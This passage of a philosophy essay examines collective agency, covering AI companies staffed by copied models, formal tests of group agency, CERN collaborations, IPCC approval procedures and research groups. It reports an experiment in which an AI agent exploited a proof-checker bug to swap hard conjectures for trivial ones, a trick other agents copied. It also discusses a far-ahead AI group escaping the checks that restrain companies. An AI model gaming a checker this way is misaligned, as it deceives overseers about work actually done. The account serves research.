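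- **Copying.** A human company has to recruit and train each new employee. An AI company could copy a trained worker exactly, including everything it remembers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They think that a company could start 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers off other work.
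- **Speed.** More computing power can make each AI worker think faster, so the company could have low latency as well as high throughput.
- **Shared context.** AI workers could exchange whole records of what they have seen and done, and copies of one model could even share what they learn during training. An AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management.

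With these advantages, a group of AI systems could become superintelligent in speed and in collective ability even if each member were only as clever as a typical person. It is harder to say whether the group would think better thoughts. Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, and the table shows how much worse a group can perform as a result. Genewein and colleagues suggest that human groups owe much of their intelligence to diversity, and say nobody yet knows how far a group of near-identical AI systems could match this.

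Such a group would also need a way to recognise good ideas. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct even if no human could have found it. That makes mathematics unusually well suited to generating a huge number of attempts and keeping the best. A company choosing a strategy has no comparable test and may have to wait years to learn whether it chose well.

Even proof checkers can fail when many agents try to satisfy them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The more attempts a group makes, the more likely it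 is that one will pass the check without solving the problem, so adding members can make a group's choices worse unless the checking also improves.

### What carries over from governing companies

Hillis suggests working out how to control companies before designing rules for hypothetical AIs, because companies ought to be easier to control. Some lessons from companies do seem to apply to AIs. Competition can push an organisation towards a narrow goal even if the law allows broader ones, and it will still do so when the staff are machines. Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, quotes a later remark by Chiang that most companies will prefer an AI that pursues shareholder value to one constrained by its designers' principles. If Chiang is right, a developer who builds a more scrupulous AI won't solve the problem alone, and the law will have to constrain the companies that choose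 which AI to use.

Protecting insiders who object also seems worth copying. The researchers who ran the mathematics experiment thought the honest agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters. Genewein and colleagues add that these honest agents would have to be hard to persuade and unwilling to collude, as human auditors must be.

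Other controls on companies depend on their having human members. The threat of prison deters executives who have lives outside the company, and it is unclear what would similarly deter an AI system. Employees can refuse an order that horrifies them, but if a company's workers are all copies of one model, they may all refuse or all obey. Governments can often keep up with companies, despite the companies' efforts to influence them, because companies also react slowly. Regulators who take a year to respond to a human company would be much further behind one that works a hundred times faster.

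Yudkowsky also points out that each company faces rivals, governments, trading partners and a public who all think at human speed and are at least as intelligent as it is. A group of AI systems would be in a similar position only if other AI systems of about the same ability opposed it. If one group got far ahead, it would escape the balance that restrains companies. He therefore rejects the argument that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than companies have been. Societies have coped with companies partly because companies are slow and need human cooperation, so this record is weak evidence about how societies would cope with an agent that is fast and doesn't need that cooperation.

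## How to test whether a group is acting as one agent

Anyone who worries that companies have the wrong goals, or that a group of AI systems might acquire goals of its own, needs a way to tell whether a group has goals at all. Watching what it does isn't enough, because one can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees, exactly as it would if that were its goal. Similarly, one could say that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill.

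The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell ran into a problem when they studied how to infer goals from behaviour. If a system values every outcome at zero, no action is better for it than any other, so whatever it does is optimal. An observer can attribute this empty goal to anything that produces outputs, and no behaviour will count against it. One could equally say that rush-hour traffic has the goal of moving slowly. A useful test has to distinguish that goal from a company's goal of making a profit.

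### Pettit's two kinds of robustness

Pettit requires an agent to pursue its goals robustly, which means it must keep pursuing them both when its internal make-up changes and when its situation changes. An insurance company can replace half its staff and still try to make money from insurance, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second if it also raises premiums in response to a run of floods and rewrites its contracts in response to a new law.

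Rush-hour traffic persists when its drivers change, but not when the situation does. Different drivers fill the same road every evening, but if half of them stayed at home, the rest would go faster. A firm may have the opposite weakness, handling every new situation well but only while its founder is in charge. In that case, one would suspect that the agent is really the founder.

Both requirements concern what a group would do if things were different, which a bystander rarely gets to see. Pettit thinks that people mostly detect group agents by dealing with them. A customer complains to a bank, the bank promises a refund, and the customer sees whether the money arrives. Each exchange puts the bank in a slightly new situation, and the customer often speaks to a different employee, so ordinary dealings test both kinds of robustness. These dealings also depend on the group's ability to speak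 for itself. Pettit's five elements of group agency include authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice and having a capacity for commitment.

Dealing with a bank gives good evidence that it is an agent, but a swindler with headed notepaper can answer letters and pay small refunds for months with no organisation behind the name. Other groups, such as a set of AI systems that interact only with one another, have no spokesman to deal with, so investigating them would require an experiment.

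### Changing what actions achieve

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

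Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and it is 0.30 if it heads left.

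Someone who only watches the mouse head right can't tell whether it wants cheese or always turns right. An experimenter can find out by putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and letting the mouse learn this over many trials. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. It will also head left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice now sends it the wrong way three times out of four. The mouse needs time to learn because it can't respond to a change it doesn't know about. Likewise, a company would need time to notice that its market had changed before anyone could conclude that it didn't care.

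Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, because it wanted to reach a particular square only to get cheese. Similarly, a company that wants market share only for profit would stop competing for customers if its profit no longer depended on market share.

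Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what one includes in the system. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so on this definition the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a machine learning system with a frozen policy usually isn't an agent, but the training process is. The distinction also applies inside companies. A branch office that can only follow head office's rulebook will keep following it when the rules start to lose money, but the branch and the people who write the rulebook can together respond by changing the rules.

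This test is better at finding decisions that serve a goal than at counting the agents who make them. When Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a person and a robot with a shared goal, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would presumably do the same with the bathers who rescued the child, since they all wanted to save the child.

### From many decision-makers to one

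Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, take up the question of when several agents amount to one. They call a group a collective agent if one can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but they specify what successful prediction requires:

1. **Model the individuals.** The detailed model has a variable for each thing that someone does or that happens as a result. Each variable also has a *mechanism*, meaning the rule that determines its value. A person's mechanism is his or her policy, and it may depend on other people's policies and on what actions lead to.
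2. **Model the group.** The coarser model leaves out much of the detail and has one decision-maker in place of several.
3. **Connect the models.** One mapping, τ, translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the coarser one. Another, ω, translates interventions, which are deliberate changes to the mechanisms.
4. **Intervene and compare.** The investigator makes a change y in the detailed model, lets everyone adjust, and translates the outcome. The result must match what happens in the coarser model after the translated change ω(y).
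5. **Look for a goal.** The decision-maker in the coarser model must choose the best policy for some goal in every context, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms.

If V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and V* for those in the coarser one, the matching requirement is

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

for every change y that ω covers, and also when there is no change at all.

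Suppose a government taxes plastic packaging, and two models predict how a manufacturer will respond. In the detailed model, the tax cuts several managers' bonuses, and each manager responds separately. In the coarser model, the tax raises the costs of a single agent, the company. If both models predict the same amount of packaging, and still agree when wages, fuel prices and demand change, one can treat the company as a single agent for these purposes. Agreement about the tax alone would be much weaker evidence.

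The search for a goal has the flaw that Ng and Russell found, since every variable in every model counts as an agent with the empty goal. Describing a system this way leads to no false predictions only because it leads to no substantive ones. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it would respond differently to the same inputs in two contexts.

That excludes the rock, but a system that changed its policy arbitrarily whenever circumstances changed would still qualify under a goal that made every outcome equally good. To say anything informative about a group, we also need a goal that some of its possible responses would have failed to serve.

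### A goal that neither part has

In a common kind of machine-learning system called an *actor-critic*, the critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict the reward accurately, whether it is high or low. Together they maximise the reward, although neither has that as its goal.

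The simplest version has two actions and two states of the world, 0 and 1. Let s be the probability that an action leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in each state. An accurate critic gives the action a score of

(1 − s) × r₀ + s × r₁

which is also the probability that the action brings a reward. The actor therefore makes the same choice as a single agent that maximises reward. For example, suppose that r₀ is 0.2 and r₁ is 0.9, and that s is 0.3 for the first action and 0.6 for the second. The scores are 0.41 and 0.62, so the actor takes the second action. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the scores become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to the first. Kenton and colleagues had suggested describing the pair as one agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the description matches the detailed model under every intervention that the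 translation covers.

Studying the parts alone can therefore be misleading. Kenton and colleagues discuss a seemingly reasonable diagram of the system that shows only the critic making decisions. The diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, but in practice the system tries to influence both. A company could be organised similarly, with forecasters paid for accuracy and buyers paid for following the forecasts. It might pursue profit very effectively even though nobody's pay depended on profit.

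The members of a collective agent thus need not share its goal, and sharing a goal is not enough to make them a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff: 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If each chooses the best response to what the other is doing, they can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both, so the coarser model, which treats the two as one agent, doesn't match. It would match if each agent chose on the correct assumption that the other would adapt to its choice. Whether these two count as one agent therefore depends on how they take each other into account, which a test that looks only for a common goal would miss. This fits Rovane's emphasis on whether people reason together.

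### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules some collective agents out. Their Proposition 16 makes these assumptions:

- The coarser model matches the detailed one as described above, and every setting of the coarser model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model.
- The translation never merges different inputs to the group's decision into one.
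- Every part that contributes to the decision has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

It follows that the decision-maker in the coarser model is not a non-trivial agent.

Each context that the group might face corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The parts have fixed policies, so they respond to a given input in the same way after any such change. The translation keeps the inputs distinct, so the group's decision also depends on a given input in the same way in every context. A non-trivial agent must respond differently in at least two contexts, so the group does not qualify as one.

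The assumption about inputs is necessary because a model that omits details of the inputs can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a clerk approves every application from an existing customer and rejects all others. If the coarser model records only that an application arrived, the approval rate will rise whenever existing customers make up a larger share of applicants, and the clerk will seem to have changed policy. A model that also recorded whether each applicant was an existing customer would show that the clerk was following the same rule throughout.

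The proposition also covers software tools that answer each request by an unchanging rule, because a fixed policy can still produce different outputs for different inputs, as with the clerk. It doesn't cover a group that includes a person who adapts. It also doesn't imply that parts that adapt will form an agent, since the two agents stuck at 0 both adapt and still fail to match the coarser model.

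### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To try out the framework on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens living in five countries, the smallest with 99 people and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but total world pollution harms them all. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

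where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d differ from person to person. The researchers then lowered a for many citizens by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new *Nash equilibrium*. This is an outcome in which no citizen could do better by acting differently while everyone else carried on as before.

The coarser model has only five players, the countries. Each country has a utility of the same form, with its own values of a, b and d, and picks its best pollution level given what the others do. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how the countries' preferences change when the citizens' preferences change. They then tested it on 500 new examples and compared its predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same.

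| Voting method | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves vote, citizens report how they value pollution, and the country picks the level with the highest total value. Payments give everyone a reason to report honestly. A country's total value has the same mathematical form as one citizen's utility, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew beforehand that each country would behave exactly like an agent. The 95.0 per cent figure therefore measures how well the network learned the translation.

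Treating countries as agents still removed most of the error under *median voting*, in which the middle vote wins. This result is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed. Under a *random dictator*, where the country follows the preferences of one citizen drawn by lot, treating countries as agents was worse than assuming no change. The network couldn't predict who would be drawn, and no single set of national preferences could represent all the possible dictators.

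The citizens in the simulation act strategically, and two of the three voting methods still produce countries that behave much like single agents. Strategic members therefore don't by themselves prevent a group from behaving as one agent. This bears on Moen's argument that strategic voting makes group agents redundant, although the simulation wasn't designed to test it.

We can't infer much more than that. The payments in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves vote remove any reason to lie. In this model, median voting does too, because each citizen has one preferred level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The citizens therefore gain nothing by lying, unlike Moen's judges, who gain by misreporting their beliefs. The citizens also vote on a single number, so they can't contradict themselves across connected questions as the contract court did.

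An individualist could add that the network needed data on how each of the 1,000 citizens' preferences had changed before it could predict anything about the countries. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that a model of countries would be useful if the detailed model was too slow to run or too poorly understood, or if someone wanted to know how one country would react to another's policy. Moen could accept these practical advantages and still maintain that the citizens explain what the countries do.

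### How far the result depends on the investigator

Abel and colleagues argue that any test of agency depends on four choices, which together make up a *reference frame*: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They think each choice is somewhat arbitrary, so a system can be an agent in one frame but not in another. For example, a fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in policy does. Similarly, whether Proposition 16 applies to a system with a memory may depend on whether we treat the contents of that memory as an input or as part of the system's policy.

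Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. If a model leaves out what an agent really wants, the procedure will identify the nearest causes of it as the goal. A model of a company that included sales but not profit might make the company appear to want sales for their own sake. If a model leaves out a decision, the procedure will classify the direct effects of that decision as decisions. For example, if a model left out the decisions of a company's secret owner, the procedure could wrongly classify the company as an agent.

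Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by testing a system's behaviour or by looking for goals in its internal states. They recommend simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges when many agents interact.

Their conclusion seems too strong if it means that the tests can't discover anything. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but either measurement can still be wrong. The random-dictator countries failed to behave like agents in the same frame in which the other countries succeeded, and the researchers could not have produced that difference just by describing the countries differently. A result would be more convincing if it survived several reasonable choices of boundary and variables. A dispute about whether some company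 is an agent might turn out to be about whether to include its owners.

The tests are harder to apply to real organisations than to simulations. Nobody can alter a company's market hundreds of times to see how the company adjusts, so an investigator would have to rely on events such as tax changes and strikes, which usually affect many things at once. The models that Jørgensen and colleagues use also describe groups after every member has settled into a stable policy. They are less suited to groups whose members are still learning or whose strategies keep cycling.

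Even if the models match perfectly, a group may not be the kind of agent that List and Pettit have in mind. Suppose each of the five countries had one citizen as its permanent ruler. Each country would behave exactly like a single agent with its ruler's preferences, but List and Pettit wouldn't count it as an agent in addition to the ruler. An investigator who didn't know about the rulers could discover them by changing the citizens' preferences one at a time, because only the ruler's preferences would affect how each country behaved.

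## Whether laboratories and scientific communities have beliefs and goals

People say that a laboratory is trying to cure a disease, that physicists at CERN have measured a particle's mass, and that science has shown that smoking causes cancer. Each sentence ascribes a goal or a belief to some group of researchers. Whether the group is an agent depends on its organisation, and research collectives come in at least four kinds:

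- **A laboratory** is a small team, usually under one senior scientist who chooses the problems and raises the money.
- **A large formal collaboration** may have thousands of members, with elected officers and written rules about who may publish what.
- **A discipline**, such as geology, consists of everyone who works on certain problems and contributes to a common literature. It has journals and societies, but nobody is in charge of it.
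- **An open population of innovators** has no common training or membership. In the 1890s, for example, people in several countries were trying to build flying machines. Otto Lilienthal measured the lift of curved wings in Germany, Octave Chanute collected and published other people's results in the United States, and the Wright brothers began from the work of both.

Philosophers of science have mostly argued about whether laboratories and scientific communities can believe or know things, which addresses only the first of the three conditions for agency.

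### What a group of scientists can know

Gilbert argued in 2000 that scientific communities have beliefs of their own. On her account, which *Science as collective knowledge* (2013) summarises, a community believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. A geologist may privately disagree, and may even say "personally, I have my doubts", but must not deny the claim without some such qualification. Colleagues are entitled to object to an unqualified denial.

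If Gilbert is right, these commitments slow science down, because people who owe it to their colleagues not to question a belief are unlikely to look for evidence against it. Gaboardi (2025), in *Collective Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, connects this with Thomas Kuhn's idea of normal science, in which researchers solve problems within a framework they take for granted. Gilbert expects outsiders to be important in bringing about change because they never joined the commitment.

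Andersen (2017) uses the history of a famous mathematical proof to argue against Gilbert's explanation of why outsiders succeed. Outsiders may instead succeed because they know a technique that insiders don't or have no reputation in the field to lose, and insiders may keep quiet about doubts for fear of losing a grant. To support Gilbert's explanation, one would need to find colleagues complaining that a dissenter had let them down, not just that the dissenter was wrong. It is also unclear when a geologist makes the commitment. Marta and José each showed the other that they were ready to walk to the bank, but someone who learned about drifting continents from a textbook may never have expressed anything to geologists on the other side of the world.

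Brad Wray thinks that research teams can know things but that research fields, and science as a whole, cannot. According to the PhilPeople abstract of *Who has scientific knowledge?* (2007), members of a team depend on one another and organise themselves to advance a goal, and the team may adopt a view that differs from its members' views. For example, a chemist and a statistician who defer to each other outside their own specialities may write a paper whose conclusion neither would have reached alone. Geologists in different countries also depend on one another's results, so the more important difference between a team and a field is probably that a team organises its work around a goal.

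Wray has also pointed out that when someone in a team commits misconduct, investigators nearly always blame one person. Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, discusses how this could count against group knowledge, since if the blame belongs to an individual, the credit for knowing may too. But misconduct is a misleading guide to whether groups know things, because people who invent data usually hide it from their colleagues. An honest mistake in a long analysis may not be any one person's fault, and the whole team then has to correct the paper.

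Alexander Bird goes further than Wray. He holds in *Knowing science* (Bird 2022) that the scientific community as a whole is what knows scientific knowledge. In his best-known example, from an earlier article, Dr N publishes a discovery in a minor field. Some years later Dr N is dead, and the paper's few readers have died or forgotten it. Then another researcher finds the paper in an index and builds on it. Bird holds that the discovery was part of scientific knowledge the whole time, even when no living scientist knew it.

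Bird thinks that journals do for science roughly what memory does for a person. They store claims, have ways of filtering out false ones, and supply the rest for later use. This is his answer to the objection that the library held only information, which nobody knew until the second researcher read it. Science can know what is stored in its journals, just as a person who is asleep still knows their own address. Bird also thinks that the evidence in modern science is rarely something anybody saw. According to Ross's review of *Knowing Science*, this is because scientists rely on sophisticated instruments, automated analysis and the work of many specialists.

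Ronald Giere accepts that some scientific work is spread across people and machines but denies that anything other than the people knows the results. The Hubble Space Telescope needs detectors, computers, relay satellites and a team of operators to produce an image, and Giere calls the whole arrangement a distributed cognitive system. He thinks one can call it that without saying that the system knows anything, let alone has a mind, so the astronomers who study the image can be the only knowers.

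Bird and Giere disagree about whether "know" applies to a system that stores and supplies true claims, though they could agree about everything that happens at the telescope and in the library. Bird's looser use is acceptable for identifying agents, since List counts any state that depicts a system's surroundings as a representation. But this looser use makes the other two conditions, goals and action, more important.

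### How a CERN collaboration reaches a result

ATLAS and CMS are separate collaborations that run two large detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2015 they published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, accurate to within a quarter of one per cent. Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015) notes that only nine of its 33 pages were about the research, and the rest listed the authors. (By the time of Horizons' *A new world record for participating authors*, a 2021 paper on Covid vaccines had taken the record.)

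At ATLAS, a small group of physicists carries out an analysis and drafts the paper. An internal editorial board questions their methods. The draft then goes to the whole collaboration for comments, which the analysts must answer, and senior officers sign off on the final version. The officers get their authority from the Collaboration Board. The ATLAS Collaboration's *The Collaboration* explains that the Board elects a spokesperson every two years, for at most two terms. An older page, *ATLAS Authorship Committee*, describes a publications committee of 12 people whom the Board appoints for two years.

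The reviewers and officers can stop a paper. An ordinary member has no veto, but a good objection can hold up publication until somebody answers it, and a member who remains unconvinced can ask to come off the author list. Members may still have private doubts after publication, but they can't use the collaboration's data to publish a rival measurement on their own. When they speak for ATLAS at conferences, they present its approved results. This is close to what Gilbert describes, except that the constraints on members come mostly from written rules.

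The collaborations combined data, whereas the contract court combined its judges' opinions. Hardly any of the 5,154 authors could have had an independent opinion about the mass of the Higgs boson to that precision. Their judgments mattered mainly in the review, where members had to decide which sources of error to allow for and how large those errors were. Asking members beforehand what they thought would therefore not have revealed what the collaborations would conclude.

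ATLAS can also speak as a single body on matters other than physics. In 2007 its Board unanimously endorsed a statement on open access to research that began "We the ATLAS Collaboration". In writing their joint paper, ATLAS and CMS acted together, as the bathers did when they rescued the child, but they didn't form a third body of this kind. Each kept its own officers, detector and rules.

### Papers for which no author can vouch

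*When Authorship Isn't Enough*, an interview study of CERN physicists, finds that large collaborations increasingly resemble organisations, while the institutions of science still reward individuals.

ATLAS and CMS list everyone as an author because they see no fair way to divide the credit. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five functions of authorship, and assigning credit is only one of them. The others are to show readers who is making a claim, help them judge whether to believe it, identify who must answer for mistakes, and support a market in ideas. A list of 5,154 names assigns credit tolerably well, but it is much less useful for finding out who can answer for the result.

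The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg argue that for some papers, nobody can say what standard of caution the conclusion meets. They have in mind research that many specialists carry out at many sites, without anyone controlling all the decisions. Suppose forty hospitals test a drug, and the staff at each have to decide whether a faint rash counts as a side effect. If they count every rash, they may make a safe drug look dangerous, and if they ignore faint ones, they may miss a real danger. Sensible people weigh these risks differently, and they seldom write down how they did so. The person who analyses the results sees only a column of numbers, so even if all the authors are honest and competent, none of them can tell how each hospital weighed the risks.

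The obvious reply is that the group can vouch for the paper even if no member can. Wray has suggested something like this, describing co-authors as a plural subject that is more than the sum of the individuals. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg are more inclined to give up on authorship for such papers, because the forty hospitals never agreed on a standard that the group could defend.

Whether a collaboration can itself be an author seems to depend on whether it is already organised to examine and revise its claims. ATLAS has people whose job is to question the choices behind an analysis before the collaboration puts its name to it, and officers who can order a correction afterwards. Forty hospitals that share only a spreadsheet have neither, and putting everybody's name on a paper doesn't organise them in this way.

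### How governments approve a climate summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose members are governments. It recruits scientists to assess the published research on climate change in very long reports, each with a short Summary for Policymakers. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) and the account in *The Politics of Approval* give the following sequence:

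1. The authors draft the chapters, and outside experts and governments review them.
2. The two scientists who chair the working group prepare a draft summary with some of the authors.
3. Government delegates go through the summary line by line. The authors of each part say whether a proposed change is consistent with the chapters.
4. If delegates can't agree, some of them meet the authors separately to look for acceptable wording.
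5. When the working group has approved the summary, the full Panel decides whether to accept it but can't change it.

Under the IPCC's principles (2013), a working group's conclusions become official IPCC views only at the last step. The authors then make any changes needed to keep the chapters consistent with the summary, and must list those changes in writing.

No single government has a formal veto. The Panel has to seek consensus, and if that fails, it records the differing views. In 1995 Saudi Arabia objected to a sentence about the science, but gave way when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Several determined governments have much more influence together. In 2014 delegates spent three days arguing about how to group countries by income and emissions, because the grouping might affect negotiations over who should cut emissions. They couldn't agree, so the summary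 lost four figures and all the related paragraphs. The authors can usually keep out a claim that their chapters contradict, but they can't stop governments from removing a claim that the chapters support.

The result resembles what List and Pettit expect from a group that requires near-unanimity. Its judgments are unlikely to contradict one another, but it makes no judgment on some of the questions that matter most to its members. Delegates also add text. The 2022 summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Saudi Arabia asked seven times for the word "unabated" to be added to sentences about emissions.

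Approval binds governments only loosely. In December 2018, two months after the IPCC approved the summary of its report on 1.5 degrees of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks. A government can also leave the IPCC, as the United States announced in January 2026 that it would, according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). Scientists remain free to publish elsewhere, and those whose figures were cut in 2014 published them in the journal *Science*.

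The IPCC has official views, a mandate to assess climate science, and procedures for publishing its assessments, so it has a reasonable claim to be an agent when it writes a report. Its claim is much weaker when it plans. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed, for the sixth time running, to agree when to publish the next set of three reports. Some wanted all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wanted the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026) reports the argument that, without a delay, authors chosen only in August 2025 would have to rush. In December, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), the members agreed a budget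 for 2027 and put off the timetable until March.

An individualist can explain this deadlock well by what each government wants, and adding that the IPCC wants to publish its reports explains little more. The same explanation works less well for the summaries, because the governments have to bargain over a text that the chapters constrain.

### Where each kind of collective falls short

The IPCC's members are governments, not climate scientists, although it is sometimes taken to speak for climate science. A discipline has no comparable procedure for forming a collective view. The table compares the four kinds of collective on the three conditions.

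| Collective | Representations | Goals | Action in pursuit of the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Yes, in its records and agreed findings | Yes, but often only those of its head | Yes |
| Large formal collaboration | Yes, in its approved results | Yes, within its research programme | Yes, but it depends on other bodies for staff and money |
| Discipline | Yes, in its literature, if Bird is right | None of its own | Only its members and organisations act |
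| Open population | Scattered, with nobody to reconcile them | At most, similar goals in different people | Only individuals and small teams act |

A laboratory, like a firm that depends on its founder, may have no goals apart from those of the person who runs it. If the others carry on with the same programme after that person leaves, and adapt it to new findings, the laboratory has a good claim to be an agent. If they leave for other jobs instead, the laboratory was probably just a group of people helping one scientist.

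ATLAS passes this test, since its spokespersons come and go. Its agency is limited, though, because universities and research institutes employ most of its members and pay for much of its work. It can decide which measurements to make, but it can't stop a university from moving its physicists to another project. A company that depends on one bank is limited in a similar way. ATLAS still has goals and acts on them.

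The aeroplane builders of the 1890s were even further from being a group agent. Many of them wanted to fly, but each was working toward his own flight. When Lilienthal died in a gliding accident in 1896, the others had no procedure for deciding together what to try next, so each drew his own conclusions.

### Why a discipline can know things without wanting anything

Disciplines are the hardest case because their literature works rather like a memory. Bird also says that the goal of science is to acquire knowledge, as Jhun (2025) explains in *Knowing Science*. A discipline would therefore seem to have both beliefs and a goal.

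But an activity can have a goal without being an agent. Checkmate is the goal of chess in the sense that it counts as winning, although chess itself isn't trying to achieve it. Knowledge may be the goal of geology in the same sense. It is the standard by which geologists judge each other's work, and there needn't be an agent beyond the geologists themselves that is trying to meet it.

A scientific discipline also doesn't act on its knowledge as an agent does. A company's departments use its sales forecast to pursue the company's targets. But when geologists publish a map of a rock formation, an oil company may use it to decide where to drill, a campaign group to argue against drilling, and a student to choose a thesis topic. Their goals differ and sometimes conflict. Geology has no procedure for choosing between these goals, and nothing it does as a whole depends on the map.

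Someone might answer that a discipline could have a goal that none of its members has, like the actor and critic that together maximise reward. Philip Kitcher has argued that scientists who compete for credit may divide their work among rival theories more sensibly than if they all pursued the most likely one. The field might then look like a single investigator dividing their time wisely.

We can test whether a discipline pursues knowledge by looking at cases where researchers can earn credit without producing it. If journals prefer surprising results to sound ones, ambitious researchers will produce surprising results. A discipline that was pursuing knowledge would notice and change the rewards. Something like this happened in psychology, where many well-known findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, and some journals began to accept studies based on their plans,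 before anyone knew the results. But the change took decades, and it happened because particular psychologists and editors campaigned for it while others carried on as before. That looks more like a change of habits in a population than a decision by an agent. Psychologists could speed up the next correction by giving some body the power to set rules for every journal and laboratory, but the agent would then be that body and the people it governed, who would form a very large formal collaboration.

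## When tools and the people who choose among their outputs become an agent

Geologists share a huge literature but have no procedure for deciding together what to do with it. A small research group can have both, even if software does much of the searching. Suppose a foundation pays eight chemists to look for a drug for a strain of tuberculosis that resists the usual antibiotics. They give a program a description of one of the bacterium's proteins, and it proposes 10,000 molecules that might block that protein. The program is a non-agentic tool because it answers each request without pursuing a goal across requests. The chemists are human selectors because they choose which molecules to recommend.

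Whether the chemists and the program together are an agent depends on what other features the group has. One can add features one at a time to a bare version of the group and see when it meets List's three conditions of having representations, having goals and acting on them.

### Adding one feature at a time

In the simplest version, the chemists run the program once, recommend a molecule to the foundation and go back to their other jobs. The group meets none of the conditions. Each chemist has beliefs and goals, and if they picked the molecule together they shared an action, like the bathers who rescued the child. But if the molecule turned out to damage liver cells, nothing about the group would determine what it tried next, and one could only guess what these eight people would want to do.

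Now suppose they keep a shared record. The foundation has some of the molecules tested, the chemists enter the results, and the program uses the whole record to propose the next 10,000. This gives the group representations. After a few rounds, its next choice may depend on thousands of results that no chemist remembers. Swapping the results for two families of molecules would test whether the record guides the search. If it does, the next proposals should come from the wrong family, and repeat tests should eventually bring the search back. If neither happens, the record is only an archive. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, notes that in groups of AI agents, an entry in memory can become what the system lastingly treats as true. The chemists run the same risk, because one false result that nobody repeats could misdirect them for years.

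A record can serve any purpose. One chemist may use it to look for the most potent molecule and another to look for one that will make a good paper. So the group adopts a standing criterion: it wants a pill that kills the resistant strain, is safe to take for six months and costs less than a dollar a day. This gives the group a goal if the criterion still governs the choices after the choosers change. One way to test this is to bring in people who prefer unusual chemistry and see whether they still pick cheap, safe molecules. Bringing in chemists who are just as keen to cure tuberculosis as those they replace would be a much weaker test, because they might choose the same molecules without any criterion. The group could also change the criterion, say from a pill to an injection, and the choices should then change too, even those of chemists who voted against the change.

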